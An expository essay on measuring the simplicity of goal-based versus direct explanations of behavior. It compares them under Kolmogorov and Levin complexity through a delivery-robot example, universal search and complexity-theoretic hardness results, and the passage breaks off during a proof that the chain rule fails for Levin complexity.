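# Counting computation as well as length when a goal is used to explain behavior

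## Two ways to describe the same behavior

Goal attribution is the claim that a system's pursuit of a stated goal explains its behavior. People constantly make such claims about animals, machines and one another, as when they say that a cat wants to go out or that a chess program is trying to trap the queen. Other explanations of the same behavior list or compute the system's responses without mentioning a goal. To choose between the two kinds, philosophers and computer scientists often appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler explanation deserves more belief, and they often measure simplicity by length. Goals tend to count as simple by that measure because they take few words to state. But a person who knows only the goal still has to work out which actions serve it, and this can take an enormous amount of computation. Several measures from the theory of computation count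 that work as well as length, and they do not always favor the shorter explanation.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the two approaches stances. From the physical stance, one predicts a system from its makeup and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and predicts it from its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gave both stances a mathematical form. A "device" is a mapping from inputs to outputs, while the description of an "agent" specifies the function it optimizes. The device description fits a falling stone better, since a wish to reach the ground does not explain why the path is a parabola. Either description could suit a thermostat, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. The go-playing program AlphaGo has a policy network, a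 neural network that proposes moves, which plays at a high level even without search. A mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so the one-line goal description, "it wants to win at go", is far shorter.

### Policies, goals and planners

Both kinds of explanation have to account for the system's policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of observations and actions. Behavior in this sense includes what the system would do in situations that never come up, as well as what it did.

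A goal ranks the ways things could go. Orseau and colleagues write it as a utility function, which assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. An ideal agent maximizes the expected sum of these numbers, with later numbers counting for less. An environment model gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the latest action. A planner computes actions from a goal and an environment model. A goal-plus-planner description is a program that contains a goal, an environment model and a planner, and outputs the policy when it runs. A direct description is a program that outputs the same policy without representing or searching for a goal, such as a table or a set of rules.

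Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as p(R) = π. They hold the environment fixed, so their planner p takes only a reward function R and returns a policy π. They call the pair (p, R) compatible with the policy if the equation holds. Any reward function can be paired with any policy in this way, because a planner can ignore its input and always return that policy. A goal can be just as empty, since one that rewards doing what the system already does fits any behavior. A fit between goal and behavior therefore proves little unless some criterion limits which descriptions are acceptable, and the usual criterion is length.

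Orseau and colleagues compared two such descriptions in a small simulated grid, where a triangle moves among walls and four colored balloons. A deterministic device in this world is a table that gives one of four moves for each of 24 contexts (what lies ahead, combined with the last move). There are 4^24 such tables, so specifying one takes 48 bits. An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon, so specifying its goal takes 2 bits. The researchers scored each hypothesis by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed moves, so lower is better. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis scored 18.01 and the agent hypothesis 37.48. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the device hypothesis scored 18.16 and the agent hypothesis 11.31. But to score the agent hypothesis, the researchers first had to solve the planning problem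 for every balloon, and the scores leave out that computation. The omission hardly matters on a small grid, but in a larger world planning could take far more computation than everything else combined.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

To compare descriptions of arbitrary behavior, one needs a language in which to write all of them, and computer programs are the most general choice. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In the notation of Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*,

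K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits and U is the reference machine, a fixed universal computer. The string that repeats "01" 32 times has a short description, namely those words, while a patternless string of the same length has none that improves on writing it out. For a policy, the program receives a history as input and returns an action. No algorithm computes K for every object. One can keep finding shorter programs, but in general one can never be certain of having found the shortest.

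K depends on the reference machine, though only to a limited degree. Suppose that U′ is a second universal machine. Someone can write, once and for all, an interpreter that lets U run programs meant for U′. With the interpreter in front of it, any program for U′ also works on U, and the same holds in the other direction. Hence

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c,

where the constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. This is the invariance theorem. As for the size of c, Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a paper from 1965, guessed that reasonable choices would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That is a small amount beside the text of *War and Peace*, which was Kolmogorov's example, but a large one beside a goal that takes a few hundred bits to state. The theorem also leaves room for unreasonable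 machines. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, one can construct a language in which a favored goal and planner have the one-character program "0" and all their rivals have extremely long ones.

Nobody has found a machine that is clearly the natural choice. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the stationary distribution it requires does not exist. Requiring the chosen machine to have a short interpreter on some other machine doesn't settle the matter either, because the other machine would then need justification. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the problem as a choice of encoding scheme for programs, where intuitions about naturalness are easier to defend, but acknowledges that this is no solution. The choice of machine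 matters more when lengths are converted to probabilities. If every hypothesis has a prior probability proportional to 2^−K, changing the machine can multiply that probability by as much as 4^c, according to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026). With c = 100, the factor is 2^200.

### Why K ignores running time

K counts only a program's length in bits, so a program that prints its output at once and one of the same length that runs for a billion years count the same. As Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) put it in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, K "places no bound on how long that program may take". Leaving out time makes the measure depend less on the choice of machine, because an interpreter that lets one machine run another's programs adds a fixed number of bits once but can slow down every step of a run.

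Kolmogorov listed the omission as an important disadvantage of the definition and said he planned to study how the program length needed depends on the difficulty allowed. He never published a paper on this. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) suggests two possible reasons. One is that there is no "right" model of computation in which to count steps. The other is that questions about time-limited complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs an object within a fixed number of steps) quickly run into the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP.

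Semenov and colleagues also give a short proof that some objects have short programs but no short fast ones. Let t(n) be any computable time limit. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so at least one n-bit string is not produced by any of these programs within t(n) steps. The first such string in alphabetical order therefore has no program that is both fast and shorter than n bits. It does have a short slow program, which runs every program shorter than n bits for t(n) steps each, then prints the first n-bit string that none of them produced. This program needs to contain only the number n, which takes on the order of log n bits, and a fixed amount of code. For a string of a million bits, that is some tens of bits plus the code.

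Semenov and colleagues take a more familiar example, the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1, from a 1979 paper by Leonard Adleman. This short description identifies the number completely, but finding its digits requires factoring.

### A delivery robot

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot has m jobs, and the route for each job takes 20 bits to write down, such as one bit for a left or right turn at each of 20 junctions. That makes 2^20 possible routes, about a million. We can describe the robot's policy with a goal (deliver by the shortest route), a map and a crude planner, which together take 500 bits. The planner tries every route and spends 2^10 steps on each, for a total of 2^30 steps, about a billion, per job. We can also describe the policy with a table that lists the route for each job. The table takes 20m bits, ignoring the short code that reads it, and each lookup takes only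 a few steps. Both programs receive the job as input, so neither has to store the jobs.

The robot example also stipulates that the routes have no direct description shorter than the table, which leaves search as the only way to save bits. Actual routes would rarely meet this condition, since many would share the same stretch of main road and a few rules could exploit that. Semenov and colleagues proved that some objects have a short slow program and no short fast one, but they did not show that street maps produce such objects.

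By length alone, the table and the goal-plus-planner description tie at 25 jobs, with 500 bits each. Each further job adds 20 bits to the table and nothing to the goal-plus-planner description, so the table is longer from the 26th job and reaches 20,000 bits at a thousand jobs. The choice of reference machine can shift this crossover. It may change each length by up to c bits, and therefore the difference between them by up to 2c, which would move the crossover by up to c/10 jobs, or 30 jobs if c is 300. The goal-plus-planner description still eventually becomes shorter on any reference machine, because only the table keeps growing.

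K typically gives this result. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proves that the simplest sequence of t optimal actions has a complexity of at most K(environment) + K(t) plus a constant, where the environment includes its rewards. The proof uses a planner much like the robot's, a program that simulates the environment, tries every possible sequence of actions and keeps the best. A similar bound holds for the simplest optimal policy. A simple world with simple rewards therefore never requires behavior that is complex as measured by K, however hard that behavior is to find. The paper notes that the bound on action sequences fails for measures that take time into account, and gives chess as an example. Even for someone who knows the rules and the opponent's moves, the computation needed to find the quickest win is far from trivial, although the search would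 succeed given infinite time.

Each additional job therefore saves the goal-plus-planner description 20 bits relative to the table but adds 2^30 steps to its running time. At 26 jobs, it is 20 bits shorter than the table and takes about 28 billion steps. K measures only program length, so those steps don't count against the goal, and they wouldn't even if each job took 2^300 steps. One way to count them is to use Levin complexity, which is program length plus the logarithm of running time.

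### Whose computation?

Whether the steps should count depends on what they are meant to represent, and people may mean any of three things by "the cost of computation".

K does not measure the computation that a system does when it acts. A robot that carries the planner on board runs 2^30 steps before each job, while a robot that carries the finished table needs only a few. K is the same for both because it depends only on the policy, and the two robots have the same policy.

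Another is precomputation, the work done before the system acted. Something had to fill in the second robot's table. If a computer at the depot ran the planner overnight for all m jobs, it used m × 2^30 steps, exactly as many as the first robot uses if it carries out all the jobs. The search still happened, but earlier and on a different machine. Similarly, AlphaGo's policy network can choose a move without searching only because it was trained for a long time before the game.

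The remaining computation is done by an observer who wants to predict the system. A clerk at the depot who needs to know the robot's next turn can run the planner, which takes 2^30 steps, or read the table if a copy is at hand. If the clerk only needs to know whether the parcel will arrive, the goal gives the answer with almost no computation. The amount of computation therefore depends on the question and on the observer's resources, even when the robot stays the same. Orseau and colleagues accept that whether to treat a system as an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. They suggest that the prior probabilities could reflect the observer's computational limits.

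The running time in a complexity measure belongs to the program that serves as the description, so it can differ from both the observer's computing time and the system's. It matches the observer's if the observer predicts by running that program, and the system's if the system runs the same program. The robot with the planner on board does run the program in the goal-plus-planner description. The robot with the table does not, since the description takes a billion steps per job and the robot performs hardly any of them. Counting those steps against the goal because the robot does not search makes a claim about the robot's internal workings, which inspecting its software could settle. If the reason is instead that the steps make the goal a slow way to predict the robot's turns, the claim is about the observer and applies equally to both robots.

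## Levin complexity: program length plus the logarithm of running time

Levin complexity counts the steps that Kolmogorov complexity leaves out, on a logarithmic scale. Its definition is

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log t : U(p) = x within t steps },

where ℓ(p) is again the length of the program p in bits and U is the reference machine. The minimum covers every program that outputs x, so a long program can come out ahead of a short one if it is fast enough. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. The delivery robot's planner, which takes 2^30 steps for each job, therefore adds about 30 bits to its 500-bit description if t is the time per job.

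Levin complexity goes back to Leonid Levin's 1973 paper on search problems. Levin defined it in a short passage on computing time in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). The definition uses natural logarithms, so each bit of program length counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing Levin's values by ln 2 converts them to bits.

### Why the logarithm

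Suppose a lock opens for only one string of n bits, and testing a guess takes a single step. One program contains the combination and prints it, so it is about n bits long and finishes almost at once. Another program contains the test and tries every string in turn, which can take up to 2^n steps. The logarithm of 2^n is n, so the search can add as much to the total as n bits of program length. The searching program then has a slightly higher total because it also has to contain the test. If only length counted, it would have a much lower total than the first program, since it needs only the test and the number n.

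Search saves bits under Kt only when it is faster than trying every possibility. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever the next bit is right, a program can find the n-bit combination one bit at a time in at most 2n steps. For n = 40, the running time adds between 6 and 7 bits, while writing the combination down would add 40.

The logarithm of running time is small compared with the length of most programs. A machine that performs a billion steps per second completes about 2^55 steps in a year and about 2^88 in the age of the universe, so any computation it could have finished by now would add at most about 88 bits. Running time can therefore decide between two descriptions of similar length, but it can't offset a difference in length of thousands of bits unless the slower program needs far more steps than any real computer could perform.

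### Which machine, and which output

Running time depends more on the model of computation than program length does, but taking the logarithm removes most of this dependence. A universal Turing machine can simulate t steps of another Turing machine in at most c × t log t steps, where c depends on the simulated machine (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2006, *Power from Random Strings*). The logarithm of this bound is log t + log log t + log c, and for t = 2^30 the middle term is only about 5 bits. Some other models, including the one Levin used, allow simulation with at most a constant-factor slowdown. In those models, changing the machine changes Kt by at most a constant, as it does with K.

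For a policy, one must also choose whether t is the time to print every action or the time to compute one. Allender and colleagues use the second kind of limit for strings. Their program receives a position i and only has to determine the bit at that position, and t limits the time for each position. This version agrees with Levin's up to a term of about log |x|, where |x| is the length of x. By the same reasoning, the choice changes the complexity by about 20 bits for a policy that covers a million histories.

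### Why Kt can be computed

No algorithm computes K, because a short program that is still running might yet stop and print x, and there is no general way to tell whether it will. Under Kt, a program can be ruled out once it has run too long. For example, a 10-bit program must finish within 2^30 steps for its total to be at most 40.

One can list every object with Kt up to n by running each program of length ℓ ≤ n for 2^(n−ℓ) steps and recording its output. There are at most 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so the programs of each length take at most 2^n steps in total, and all n lengths take at most n × 2^n. The factor n disappears if the programming language allows no program to be the beginning of another, because the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs is then at most 1. Levin gives the running time as e^n steps, which is 2^n when n is in bits, and adds that, up to a constant factor, Kt is the smallest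 measure whose objects can be listed this fast.

To compute Kt(x), one increases n by one until x appears on the list. This must happen by the time n is slightly larger than the length of x, since a program can always contain x and print it. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice. For a 100-bit string with no shorter description, it takes about 2^100 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. It also requires a finite object. One can apply it to a policy's actions on a finite set of histories, but no procedure can check in general whether two programs agree on infinitely many histories.

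### Universal search

Levin's universal search applies a similar procedure to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. Hutter introduces it with an example of two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either one finds the answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

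Universal search runs all programs at once. A program of length ℓ gets the fraction 2^−ℓ of the time, so each extra bit halves its share. The shares can't be equal because there are infinitely many programs. Many programs never stop and many others print something useless, so the search checks each output and continues if it is wrong.

One way to divide the time is to work in rounds. In round k, each program of length ℓ ≤ k runs for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. Suppose that some program of length ℓ solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first round that gives it at least t steps, which is round ℓ + log t, rounded up. Round k takes at most 2^k steps, and all the earlier rounds together take no more than that. The whole search therefore needs at most about

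4 × 2^ℓ × t

steps. Apart from the small factor 4, the logarithm of this number is ℓ + log t. Since the argument holds for every program that solves the problem, the search is as fast as the program with the lowest total allows. Hutter accordingly describes Kt as the logarithm of the search's running time, leaving out the checks.

The search is optimal in the sense that no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If a 1,000-bit program can factor d-digit numbers in t(d) steps, universal search can factor them in at most 4 × 2^1000 × t(d) steps, however large d is. But 2^1000 is about 10^301, so the guarantee has no practical value for a program of that length. Hutter calls such constants huge and considers the search inapplicable in this form. His later algorithm removes both the multiplicative constant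 and the need to check solutions, but it has an even larger additive constant. In 2006, Jürgen Schmidhuber developed practical variants that adapt the allocation of time and reuse subroutines from easier problems.

Even so, the guarantee covers algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. An example is k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Many researchers assumed that the running time must grow as 2^(cn) for some c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog *Computational Complexity*, describes an algorithm from OpenAI whose running time grows more slowly than that. Whenever a solution exists, universal search finds it within a constant factor of that algorithm's running time. This has been true since 1973, although nobody could have known the growth rate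 until October 2026.

Universal search could also serve as a planner. A program could contain only a test for success and the search procedure, which would then find a good method. If that method is a program of length ℓ that takes t steps, the search needs about 2^ℓ × t steps, which adds ℓ + log t bits for time. Writing the method into the program instead would add ℓ bits for length and log t bits for time, the same total. The exchange rate from the lock example therefore also applies to methods.

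### Fixed time limits, random bits and guesses

Time-limited complexity, K^t, looks almost the same in print as Kt, but its t is a limit that someone chooses in advance. Programs that finish within the limit are compared only by length, and any program that needs even one more step is excluded. The delivery robot's planner is allowed under a limit of 2^31 steps per job, with no penalty for its running time, but excluded under a limit of 2^29. Allender and colleagues note that changing the reference machine might alter K^t enormously, because a program that just meets the limit on one machine may miss it on another.

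Each measure bounds the other. If Kt(x) is at most k, some program of at most k bits outputs x within 2^k steps, so K^t(x) is at most k when t = 2^k. Conversely, Kt(x) is at most K^t(x) + log t.

Other variants let the program use random bits, as many practical planners do when they sample possible futures. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) distinguishes three of them, rKt, rK^t and pK^t. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a fourth, pKt, and versions in which the program may also guess.

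| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Kt | Smallest value of ℓ(p) + log t over programs p that output x within t steps |
| K^t | Length of the shortest program that outputs x within a time limit t chosen in advance |
| rKt | Like Kt, but the program uses random bits and has to output x with probability at least 2/3 |
| rK^t | Like K^t, but the program uses random bits and has to output x with probability at least 2/3 |
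| pKt | Smallest k such that, for at least 2/3 of all random strings r, x has a Levin complexity of at most k when the program can read r |
| pK^t | Smallest k such that, for at least 2/3 of all random strings r, some program of at most k bits can read r and output x within the time limit t |
| nKt | Like Kt, but the program also receives a string of guesses; at least one string of guesses has to lead to x, and every other one to x or to a failure mark |
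| rnKt | Like nKt, but the program also uses random bits and has to meet the condition on guesses with probability at least 2/3 |

The measures that begin with r require a single program that works for most random strings, while those that begin with p allow a different program for each random string. According to Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, Kt, rKt and pKt are approximately equal under plausible assumptions about how well deterministic algorithms can replace randomized ones. If those assumptions are right, allowing a planner to toss coins makes little difference to Levin complexity.

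### How hard Kt is to compute

The listing procedure takes exponential time, and nobody knows whether a much faster method exists. Complexity theorists study this question by grouping problems into classes. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and is known to be larger than P.

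Allender and colleagues considered the strings whose Kt is at least half their length. They imagined an oracle, a hypothetical device that says in one step whether a given string is of this kind, and proved that

EXP = NP with this oracle.

An algorithm that can consult the oracle can check a proof of any "yes" answer to an exponential-time problem in polynomial time. If Kt were easy to compute, an ordinary algorithm could replace the oracle, and EXP would equal NP. An even less likely equality would also follow, since Allender and colleagues showed that a randomized algorithm can recognize these strings without error in expected polynomial time if and only if such algorithms can solve every problem in EXP.

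These results are strong evidence that Kt is hard to compute, but they don't prove it, because nobody has ruled out either equality. *Power from Random Strings* reported no known fundamental obstacle to a direct proof that the problem lies outside P. Two decades later there was still no such proof, and in October 2026 Goldberg, Hu and colleagues called the question a longstanding open problem.

The most obvious attempt to prove that no fast algorithm computes Kt fails because Kt counts running time. If such an algorithm existed, a short program could use it to go through all n-bit strings in order and print the first one whose Kt is at least n. The corresponding program for K would lead to a contradiction, because it would describe in about log n bits a string that has no description shorter than n bits. The program for Kt leads to no contradiction, because it might have to go through nearly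 2^n strings. That would add about n bits for time, so its total may well reach n.

If the time limit is fixed and large enough, the same search adds nothing to the measured complexity, and the argument works. Allender and colleagues report that Buhrman and Mayordomo proved in 1997 that, for K^t with a limit of at least 2^(n²) steps, no polynomial-time algorithm can recognize the strings whose K^t is at least their length. There is no such hardness proof for Kt itself.

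Goldberg, Hu and colleagues proved much stronger bounds for the variants with guesses. One problem they studied is deciding whether nKt(x) is at most a given number s. They showed that, for some constant ε > 0, the "yes" and "no" answers cannot all have proofs that an algorithm can check within 2^(εn) steps. An algorithm that solved the problem within that time would provide such proofs, since one could check any answer by rerunning it. Computing nKt therefore takes exponential time, and this result depends on no unproved assumptions. Earlier work had ruled out only proofs that can be checked in polynomial time.

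The researchers showed that even a rough estimate of rnKt is hard. The task is to distinguish strings whose complexity is at most a fraction γ of their length from strings that are almost incompressible. For any γ between 1/2 and 1, they proved the same kind of exponential bound, even if the algorithm that checks the proofs can use random bits. They also proved that circuits of size n^polylog(n), which is somewhat more than polynomial, cannot do this.

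These bounds do not carry over to Kt, because Kt does not involve programs with guesses. Checking whether such a program describes x requires knowing what it does for every possible string of guesses, and the number of strings can be exponential in the number of steps in a single run. Even for nKt, it remains open whether the "yes" answers alone have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time.

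### A proposed description gives only an upper bound

Any program that outputs a system's policy puts an upper bound on the policy's Kt, equal to the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Finding a better program lowers that bound. Suppose the best known goal-plus-planner description of a policy has a total of 600 bits and the best known direct description has a total of 700. The goal-plus-planner description has the lower total, but a set of rules with a total of 550 bits could still exist. The only general way to exclude every total below 600 is to run all the candidate programs, which takes about 2^600 steps.

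One way to lower the bound is to find a better planner. For example, a hypothetical courier always visits n addresses by the shortest possible tour. A crude planner tries every order. With 20 addresses there are 20!, or about 2^61, orders, and adding up the distances takes about 20 steps for each, so the running time adds 65 bits. A faster planner has the same goal and produces the same tours, but builds them up from the best partial tours. It needs about n² × 2^n steps, which adds 29 bits. If the faster planner's code is 100 bits longer, the crude planner still gives the lower total. With 50 addresses, the running time adds 220 bits for the crude planner and 61 for the faster one, so the faster planner lowers the bound by almost 60 bits despite its longer code.

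OpenAI's algorithm for k-SAT lowers bounds of this kind in theory. Trying all assignments of n variables adds about n bits for time. Fortnow reports that the new algorithm replaces n with a constant times n log log n / √(log n), apart from a small term that depends on the size of the formula. This fraction grows only slightly more slowly than n. For a million variables it is still about 0.97n, before multiplying by the constant. The algorithm doesn't improve on the roughly 2^n steps that the best methods take for the traveling salesman problem, which is the courier's problem, because translating that problem into k-SAT requires too many additional variables.

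Nobody knows how far such bounds could fall. If P equals NP, then whenever an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a plan achieves its goal, another algorithm can find such a plan in polynomial time. If finding a 1,000-bit plan took n³ steps, the running time would add about 30 bits, while trying every plan would add at least 1,000. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P and NP differ but expects no proof within a lifetime, from people or machines. Until someone proves it, it remains a conjecture that planning for some goals requires long computation even when a plan's success is easy to check.

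## When a goal and a planner beat a direct description under Levin complexity

When only length counts, the delivery robot's goal and planner become a shorter description than its table at the 26th job, however long the planner runs. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of running time to the length of each description, which delays the crossover for this robot by one job, to the 27th.

Let the goal, the map and the planner together take G bits, and let each plan take n bits. The planner tries all 2^n plans for each job and spends c steps on checking each one, so m jobs take m × 2^n × c steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives the goal-plus-planner description a total of

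G + n + log c + log m.

The table contains m plans of n bits each. A program that prints them needs about one step per bit, so its total is

mn + log(mn).

Both programs receive the list of jobs as input and have to print all the plans. Since log(mn) equals log m + log n, the term log m appears in both totals and drops out of the comparison. The goal-plus-planner description has the lower total when

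m > G/n + 1 + log(c/n)/n.

If only length counted, the condition would be m > G/n. The 1 comes from the search through 2^n plans, which adds n bits, as many as one more row of the table. The last term is the logarithm of a modest number, divided by n, so it is usually a small fraction of a job.

The robot has G = 500, n = 20 and c = 2^10. Its break-even point therefore moves from 25 jobs to about 26.3.

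| Jobs | Length of goal-plus-planner description | Length of table | Total for goal-plus-planner description | Total for table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 20 | 530.0 | 24.3 |
| 25 | 500 | 500 | 534.6 | 509.0 |
| 26 | 500 | 520 | 534.7 | 529.0 |
| 27 | 500 | 540 | 534.8 | 549.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 540.0 | 20,014.3 |

Apart from the tie at 25 jobs, K and Kt rank the two descriptions differently only at 26, where the table's Kt is lower by less than 6 bits. Changing the reference machine can have a far larger effect. If the change added 300 bits to the goal-plus-planner description and none to the table, the crossover would move by 15 jobs under K. Kt would also count the slowdown from simulating one machine on another. Allender, Koucký and colleagues, in *The Pervasive Reach of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity in Computational Complexity Theory*, put the effect of that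 slowdown at a constant times the logarithm of the object's length.

The delay stays close to one job even when nobody could carry out the search. If each plan takes 300 bits instead of 20 and everything else stays the same, the goal-plus-planner description is shorter from the second job on and has the lower total from the third, with 811.6 against 909.8. At three jobs it needs 3 × 2^310 steps and could never finish in practice, but its Kt total is still lower than that of the 900-bit table.

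G stays fixed if every address is already on the map, but the delay can be much larger if G grows with each job. If each new job requires 15 more bits of map, the goal-plus-planner description gains only 5 bits on the table per job and takes 106 jobs to reach the lower total. If each job requires 20 more bits of map, the goal-plus-planner description never reaches the lower total.

### A single plan

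With one job, the goal-plus-planner description has a total of G + n + log c, and a program that simply prints the plan has a total of n + log n. The difference is

G + log(c/n).

The planner has to read a plan to check it, so c is at least n and the difference is at least G, however long the plan is. For a 10,000-bit plan found by brute force, the goal-plus-planner description still totals at least 500 bits more than the plan written out. Under K, however, the goal-plus-planner description is shorter for any plan longer than 500 bits that has no short direct description.

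As with the combination lock, a brute-force search adds as many bits for time as writing out its result would add for length. This is true even if the search succeeds early. If the planner counts through the plans in numerical order and succeeds at the thousandth, the search adds only about 10 bits, but a direct program can contain the number 1,000 and go straight to that plan without needing the goal or the test.

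A goal can help with a single plan only if knowing it makes the plan easier to find than blind counting would. If the goal and the map take G bits to state, and the plan has a Kt of k for programs that can read them, then universal search, used as a planner, takes roughly 2^k steps, leaving out the checks. The total is then about G + k, which is lower than the plan's own Kt only if the goal and the map reduce that Kt by more than G bits.

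### A faster planner

Suppose a better planner finds each of the robot's routes in 2^15 steps instead of 2^30. If its code is no longer than the crude planner's, the goal-plus-planner description totals 515 + log m. At 26 jobs this is 519.7, compared with 529.0 for the table, so the crossover is again at the same number of jobs as under K.

The improvement saves only 15 bits, however, and faster planners usually need more code. If this one needs 40 additional bits, the goal-plus-planner description has the lower total only from the 28th job on, one job later than with the crude planner. The crude planner would then give the lower Kt total, although the other is about 30,000 times as fast.

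For a single 20-bit route, even the faster planner gives a total of 515, compared with about 24 for the direct description. For a single long plan, the comparison depends on how the planner's running time grows with n. The faster planner takes 2^15 steps at n = 20, which equals 2^(3n/4). If its running time kept growing at that rate, the goal-plus-planner description of a 2,000-bit plan would total 2,000, slightly below the 2,011 for the plan written out. A planner that needed only n³ steps would give a far lower total. The following table keeps G at 500 and assumes that the plan has no shorter direct description.

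| Running time for one n-bit plan | Plan length from which the goal-plus-planner description is favored |
|---|---|
| Not counted (K) | 501 bits |
| n³ steps | 519 bits |
| 2^(3n/4) steps | 1,957 bits |
| 2^n plans, with at least n steps for each check | Never |

When the planner runs in polynomial time, K and Kt give almost the same result. The difference between them grows without bound only when the planner has to try every option and too few tasks share its code.

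### Every possible history or only the observed actions

So far, m has been the number of jobs that someone chose to count. A policy covers every possible history, so m becomes enormous. Suppose the robot sees one of four views at each junction and makes one of two turns. That gives eight combinations per junction, so after 20 junctions there are 8^20, or 2^60, possible histories. A table with a one-bit answer for each history would take 2^60 bits, or about 144 petabytes. If a planner spends 2^30 steps on each history, its running time adds 30 + 60 = 90 bits, and the goal-plus-planner description totals 590 bits. The table's length grows in proportion to the number of histories, while the goal-plus-planner total grows only with the logarithm of that number.

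That comparison makes the direct description longer than it needs to be, because a sensible delivery robot makes the same turn at a given junction however it got there. A better table would list one turn for each junction and destination. With 1,000 of each, the table takes a million bits, while the goal-plus-planner description takes 500 bits plus 50 for time. The comparison therefore depends on the number of decisions that don't follow from one another by some simple rule. That number is much smaller than the number of histories, but often still much larger than 27.

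If histories can be arbitrarily long, no program can finish printing the policy, but one can count the time for a single answer instead. On this count, the robot's goal-plus-planner description totals 530 for any m, while the table for m jobs takes 20m bits plus a few for the lookup, so the goal and planner still have the lower total from the 27th job onward.

A record of observed actions can give the opposite result. Suppose someone has watched the robot drive the same ten routes every day for years. A table of those routes has a total of about 208, and the goal-plus-planner description has a total of about 533. Another year of watching doesn't change the difference, since repeating known routes adds the same small amount to both totals. Seventeen new jobs would change it by bringing the number of different routes to 27. Road closures would also change it if each one forced the robot onto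 a route not yet observed.

Someone who counts the whole policy assumes how the robot would act in all those unobserved situations. If the robot actually stores only ten routes and stops in every other case, its policy covers just as many histories, but a table of ten rows and one more line describes all of it. A large m favors the goal only if the robot would also pursue that goal in the unobserved situations.

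### Adding bits for the goal to bits for the behavior

It is natural to measure a goal's explanatory value in two steps, by counting the bits needed to state the goal and then the bits needed to describe the behavior once the goal is known. Under K, the two numbers add up correctly. Write K(y | x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it receives x as input. The chain rule states that

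K(x, y) ≈ K(x) + K(y | x),

with an error of at most about the logarithm of the total length. In words, as Kabanets and Kolokolova (2025), in *Kolmogorov’s Approach to P vs. NP*, explain it, the most efficient way to describe a pair is to describe one item and then describe the other for someone who already knows the first. The rule extends to any number of items, each described given all the earlier ones, although the errors add up. Levin gives a version whose error is only a constant, in which the program for y receives K(x) as well as x.

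Lee and Romashchenko (2005), in *Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited*, review the proof. One half is easy, because a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y outputs the pair. For the other half, suppose the pair has complexity k. Fewer than 2^(k+1) pairs have complexity k or less. Suppose about 2^j of them begin with x. Someone who knows x can list the second members of those pairs, and y's place in the list takes about j bits to write. At most about 2^(k−j) strings can have that many partners, so x's place in a list of such strings takes about k − j bits. Together, the two places take about k bits.

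Let x be the program that contains the robot's goal, map and planner, and let y be the robot's routes for 1,000 jobs. Given x, a few bits are enough to output y, because running the planner produces the routes. If the robot makes one wrong turn on each of three jobs and then continues by the best route, naming the jobs and junctions adds about 43 bits. So under K, we can add these 43 bits to the 500 bits for the goal, map and planner.

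The chain rule also holds with x and y exchanged, so x contains about as much information about y as y contains about x. If no program shorter than 500 bits outputs the error-free routes, the routes determine the 500-bit program up to a logarithmic error. But they do not determine which part of that program is the goal and which is the planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty remains.

Under Kt, the addition can give a badly wrong total. Ronneburger (2004), in *Kolmogorov complexity and derandomization*, proved without unproved assumptions that the chain rule fails for Kt. Goldberg and colleagues sketch the construction for programs that can consult an oracle. The version without an oracle is as follows.

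Let x be the first n-bit string in alphabetical order whose Kt is greater than n/2. Let y be the first n-bit string whose Kt is greater than n/2 even for programs that receive x as input. Both strings exist, because programs whose length plus log running time is at most n/2 produce far fewer than 2^n strings. Since each complexity is greater than n/2, their sum is greater than n.

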